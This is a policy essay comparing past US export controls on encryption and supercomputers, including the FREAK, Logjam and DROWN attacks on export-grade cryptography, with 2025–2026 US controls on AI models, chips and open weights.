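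The first attack, FREAK, became public in March 2015. An attacker between a browser and a server altered the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The server replied with a 512-bit public key, which many browsers accepted because of a flaw, even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then work out the matching private key and read the connection. In 1999, researchers had needed more than seven months and about 300 computers to break a 512-bit key of this kind. By 2015 it took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker could break it once and read many connections.

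Logjam followed in May 2015 and affected Diffie–Hellman key exchange, another public-key method. An attacker could again force the connection down to 512 bits, this time through a flaw in the protocol itself. Most of the computation needed to break a connection depended only on a large prime number the server used, and 82% of vulnerable servers used the same prime. After about a week of computing on that prime, the researchers could break each new connection in about a minute.

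The DROWN attack, published in March 2016, used SSLv2, a protocol from 1995 that still offered 40-bit export ciphers. Even browsers that did not use SSLv2 were at risk if a server still accepted it. An attacker could record a modern encrypted connection and then send the server thousands of specially made SSLv2 messages. The server's responses helped the attacker decrypt the recording. The attack also worked against a website that had switched off SSLv2 if it shared a key with an old mail server that still accepted the protocol. The researchers did the computing in under eight hours for $440.

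| Attack | Export-grade weakness | Share exposed when researchers announced it |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 512-bit RSA keys | 36.7% of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted |
| Logjam | 512-bit Diffie–Hellman keys | 8.4% of the top million websites |
| DROWN | 40-bit ciphers in SSLv2 | 33% of all servers offering encrypted web connections |

The percentages come from the researchers' internet-wide scans and count different groups of servers, so they can't be added or compared directly. They also measure how many servers were vulnerable, not how many had data stolen. The DROWN researchers said they had no reason to believe that anyone had used their attack before they announced it.

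The export controls were only one cause of FREAK and DROWN. Software makers had about 15 years to remove the weak settings, and both attacks also depended on other mistakes. But companies would have had much less reason to create 512-bit and 40-bit modes if the government had let them export stronger encryption. A limit that officials chose as a compromise in 1992 still put American and foreign users at risk more than two decades later.

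### The controls that remain

The 2000 rule kept more controls than people often assume. Companies still needed a licence to sell many non-retail products to foreign governments, and restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria stayed in place. The Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) described the three remaining parts of the policy as a review before sale, reports afterwards, and licences for sensitive customers such as foreign governments and armies. The rule was also stricter on equipment for large communication networks than on products for individuals, because intelligence agencies depended most on intercepting those networks.

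After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he gave up within weeks.

The old thresholds remain in today's American rules, though they restrict much less. The main encryption controls still apply to keys longer than 56 bits for ordinary ciphers, 512 bits for older public-key methods and 112 bits for elliptic curves, a newer public-key method that needs shorter keys. Nearly every modern product exceeds these thresholds. Companies can export most consumer products without an individual licence, although some must report to the Commerce Department or submit a product for review first. The rules are tighter for network equipment and specialised code-breaking tools, especially if the customer is a foreign government.

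The US relaxed its rules on publishing encryption source code again in 2021. People who post such code publicly now have to notify the government only if it uses non-standard cryptography, meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published. Sanctions and embargoes still apply to sales of encryption products, whatever their key length.

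## How far the cryptography history applies to AI models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had launched the models three days earlier. It couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so, as Khawam recounts, it switched both models off for every customer.

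Security writers soon compared the order with the encryption controls of the 1990s, including in LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026) and *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, an essay from ISACA, an association of IT security and audit professionals. Parts of the comparison hold up well, but the encryption dispute ended as it did partly because of features that AI models lack.

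### Where the comparison holds

Encryption software and model weights both cost almost nothing to copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the encryption rules under an earlier name, wrote in 2025 that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. Foreign supply also limits controls on both, since an American rule can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. However, foreign encryption products were about as good as American ones, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and few companies can train them.

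In both cases defenders need the controlled tool. Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, from a company that sells security software, argues that restrictions fall hardest on security teams working in the open, because attackers wouldn't apply for an export licence anyway. The June order cut off American defenders along with foreign ones. Something similar happened in the 1990s with the export version of Netscape's browser. If a company can't tell foreign customers from domestic ones, or can't afford two versions of a product, an export rule also determines what its domestic customers get.

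Advances in technology make fixed limits outdated in both cryptography and AI, but the limits have to move in opposite directions. As attackers' computers got faster, officials had to raise the 40-bit limit to keep legal products useful. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, officials would have to lower a limit of 10^26 operations to keep covering models with the same dangerous abilities. Key length also measures a cipher's strength far more precisely than training compute measures a model's ability.

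The parallel is looser for the weak export-grade settings that researchers showed how to exploit in 2015 and 2016. An old AI model doesn't weaken a new one the way a forgotten 512-bit mode weakened a modern browser. But defenders abroad who can use only a weaker model may leave flaws in software that Americans also run.

### Where it breaks down

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Its main drawback for others was that police and intelligence agencies could read less. A model that builds working exploits or helps someone make a pathogen can harm people who have never used it. Experience with strong encryption since 2000 is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if these abilities spread freely. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because the same model can help repair the flaws it finds.

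The two technologies also need different resources. A graduate student with published mathematics and an ordinary computer could write a strong encryption program. Training a flagship model takes a lot of money and scarce chips, which give governments something physical to control. In its 2025 rule on model weights, BIS claimed authority over models trained abroad if the data centre used controlled American chips. It had no comparable way to control a German company that wrote its own encryption software. However, controlling chips mainly helps governments restrict training, and it helps less as the compute needed for a given ability falls.

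A buyer could run an exported encryption program on their own computer for as long as they wanted, but a provider can quickly withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic's shutdown showed. Corgea concedes that this makes a restriction on a hosted model more enforceable than any restriction on cryptography was. It also weakens the point about attackers and licences, because an attacker who ignores a licensing office still needs an account to use a hosted model, and the provider can monitor or close that account.

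The legal position may also differ. Programmers argued in the 1990s that source code was speech, and one federal appeals court agreed in 2000. People write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are numbers produced by training. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. Printing, which worked for PGP's code, is not practical for weights. At 3,000 characters a page, the compressed weights of GLM-5.3 would fill about 230 million pages.

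### Supercomputers and the limits of control

Supercomputers are a better precedent in some ways, because the United States controlled them by computing speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An AI compute threshold instead counts the total operations in a training run.

The government kept raising the limits. In 1993 its definition of a supercomputer still started at 195 MTOPS. By January 1996 most exports up to 2,000 MTOPS needed no licence, according to Johnson's (2000) Senate testimony for the General Accounting Office. The 1996 policy sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, had a higher limit for civilian buyers than for military ones. The civilian limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 12,300 in 1999 and 20,000 in early 2000. By 2002 the limit for these countries was 190,000, about 27 times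 the 1996 figure, which meant it had doubled every 15 months on average.

Unlike the 40-bit limit on encryption, the 1996 limits drew on a published analysis, a Stanford study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*. They asked whether the basic premises of the controls were true. A 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, stated these premises roughly as follows:

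- Some problems important to national security are impossible to solve without high-performance computers, or people can solve them only in a severely degraded form.
- Countries that worry the United States have the scientific and military means to pursue such uses.
- The computers have features that make effective control possible.

These premises limit where a threshold can go. Let F be the highest performance that is already beyond control, and N the lowest performance that a feared use requires. A threshold T can work only if

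F < T < N

If T is below F, sellers need licences for machines that a hostile buyer can obtain anyway. If T is above N, the rule allows unlicensed sales of machines good enough for the feared use. Once F reaches N, no threshold can prevent that use.

A computer is hard to control if it is small, cheap and sold by many dealers. Buyers can also combine several into one system. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers as high-performance computers. F can therefore be much higher than the speed of any single machine on open sale.

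GAO reported in 1998 that Goodman and colleagues had put F at about 7,000 MTOPS. They warned that controls below that level would become less and less effective, damage the credibility of export controls and burden the computer industry unreasonably. Many of the military uses they examined needed either about 7,000 MTOPS or at least 10,000. If F doubled every 18 months, it would rise from 7,000 to 10,000 MTOPS in about nine months. A higher threshold could still restrict the most demanding uses, but each increase meant no longer restricting some of the less demanding ones.

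The test is only as reliable as the estimate of F, and officials who don't have to measure F can use the test to defend almost any limit. GAO criticised the 1995 study for offering little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. When GAO reviewed the 1999 limits, it could not assess whether they were justified, because the government relied on the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without clearly defining them.

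### Applying the test to a high-risk tier

A compute threshold for AI has a harder time with this test than the limits on supercomputers did. F rises as developers publish larger models, and N falls as better methods reduce the compute that a dangerous ability requires. If F grows by a factor of a each year and N falls by a factor of g, the two meet after

t = ln(N/F) / (ln(a) + ln(g))

years. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations with today's methods, and the largest openly published model took 10^25. At g = 3, with no growth in open models, no compute threshold can pass the test after 2.1 years. If open developers also increase their training compute fourfold a year, that happens after about 11 months.

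A capability threshold avoids half of this problem because it is set at the dangerous ability itself, so N stays fixed however cheap the ability becomes. It doesn't resolve whether anyone can already get that ability without going through a controlled provider.

For hosted flagships, F is the ability of the best open-weight model. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 roughly matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from January or February. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, so F had probably reached the bottom of the High tier by late summer, though this is inferred from test scores and is not an official rating. Access controls on a hosted model at the bottom of High can still stop careless or unskilled users. But a capable attacker can use an open-weight model instead, so the controls resemble the licence requirement for a 5,000-MTOPS computer in 1997, when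 buyers also had another source.

OpenAI's Critical tier still passes. GPT-6 Astra entered it in September 2026, and with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. It may well take longer, since closed models have recently made a large jump in hacking. Controls on hosted Critical models therefore keep the ability scarce for now, provided that nobody steals the weights and jailbreaks don't give attackers the same ability. In biology, F is too uncertain to say the same with confidence about either tier.

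An open-weight model has to be controlled before publication, because publication itself raises F. If equally capable weights are already available anywhere, holding the model back burdens its developer without keeping the ability from anyone. Holding back the first model of its kind works until another developer publishes an equal. The threshold for publication therefore moves with each new release, including releases by companies outside the regulator's reach.

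Once a model is published, only the hardware needed to run it can still be controlled. GLM-5.3 runs on a single rented server, which is as hard to control as clusters of workstations were in the 1990s. A much larger model would be easier to restrict this way, but only until someone built a smaller model with the same abilities.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

BIS adopted a rule much like the key-length limit in January 2025, in President Biden's last week in office. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS regarded training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS would normally approve exports to 18 close partners, such as Japan and Germany, and refuse them elsewhere.

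The rule controlled where companies stored the weights but placed no new restrictions on foreign customers who used the models over the internet. BIS hoped that slower diffusion would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards.

American export rules generally don't apply to published software and technology, as National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains, and BIS applied that principle by exempting open weights. A company would have needed a licence to send a model above 10^26 operations to one customer in India, but could have published the weights worldwide without one. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, criticises this gap and notes that BIS thought at the time that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

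The rule also had a mechanism that Goodman and colleagues might have recognised. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If C is the compute used for that published model, the effective threshold was

T = the larger of 10^26 and C

An open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would therefore have raised the threshold to 3 × 10^26. The encryption rules had no similar adjustment, because President Clinton had exempted encryption from the usual requirement to consider foreign supply.

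Another clause covered companies that took an open-weight model and trained it further in private. The resulting model stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model. Once that model's training compute passed 10^26 operations, the allowance would have grown in proportion to it.

But this mechanism followed F only as measured in compute, and the threshold could never fall below 10^26. A capable but efficient open model such as Kimi K2.5 would not have moved the threshold. Anthropic could have exported the weights of most of its 2026 models without a licence, including some that were more capable than every earlier model.

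Nobody found out how well the rule would have worked, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and announced that it would not enforce it. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that the Department had only announced a plan to repeal the rule, which was still legally in effect a year later, although news reports often described the announcement as a repeal.

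### What followed in 2026

BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The June order to Anthropic named two models instead of setting a compute threshold. It also treated the use of a hosted model as an export, which the 2025 rule had avoided.

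Commerce soon reversed the order. According to Corgea, Fable 5 became available to everyone again, and Mythos 5 to roughly a hundred vetted American organisations. A July essay in Lawfare argues that the reversal did not restore foreign users' trust. By then, a Japanese AI company was advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". German banks had similarly avoided US export controls in the 1990s by buying encryption from Brokat.

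A broader rule focused on chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also extends chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that the new rule formally repealed the 2025 rule, thereby removing the 10^26 limit on exporting weights.

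American policy has therefore returned to the part of the problem that most resembles controlling supercomputers. Remote access lets people get around chip controls, much as clusters let them get around limits on single machines, and the November rule tries to prevent this. Open weights remain largely outside the controls. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models apparently doesn't cover them, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. That would limit what Americans can use but could not remove copies elsewhere.

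### Which lessons survive

The most useful lesson from the supercomputer limits is that a government that sets a threshold should define what counts as beyond control, measure it regularly and publish the results. For AI, it could test the best open-weight models on private tasks after training them further, as an attacker might. If an open model reached a tier, officials would know that access controls at that level now offered much less protection, and that spending on software repairs or DNA order screening would offer more.

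The encryption rules also show that a control works best while a seller still has to deal with the buyer. That favours controls on hosted models and large chip orders over controls on files that people have already downloaded. It also favours narrow limits on particular abilities, such as building exploits, because they depend on what the user asks for, which a provider can see. The June order depended on a fact about customers that Anthropic couldn't check, so it reached American users within hours.

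The encryption controls did delay the spread of strong encryption, so opponents of controls are wrong to treat the rule change of January 2000 as proof that controls on software always fail. The controls ended partly because longer keys cost almost nothing and businesses everywhere wanted them. Neither reason applies to a closed flagship model that rivals need months and a great deal of money to match. AI might also turn out worse than encryption did, which opponents tend to overlook. Criminals use strong encryption in ransomware to lock their victims' files, but it doesn't help them break into a hospital's network, whereas a model that builds exploits could.

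Supporters make a different mistake when they credit controls for the decades in which encryption was scarce. Few people wanted encryption for much of that period, and the controls worked mainly on users who accepted whatever their software included, which someone planning a cyber attack will not do. A provider's ability to switch off a hosted model also doesn't support a licence for open weights, which nobody can switch off. Just Security published a more defensible argument in August 2026, that export controls may gain time and complicate a rival's path to the frontier, but can't determine who leads in AI once open models and the people who adapt them are widespread.
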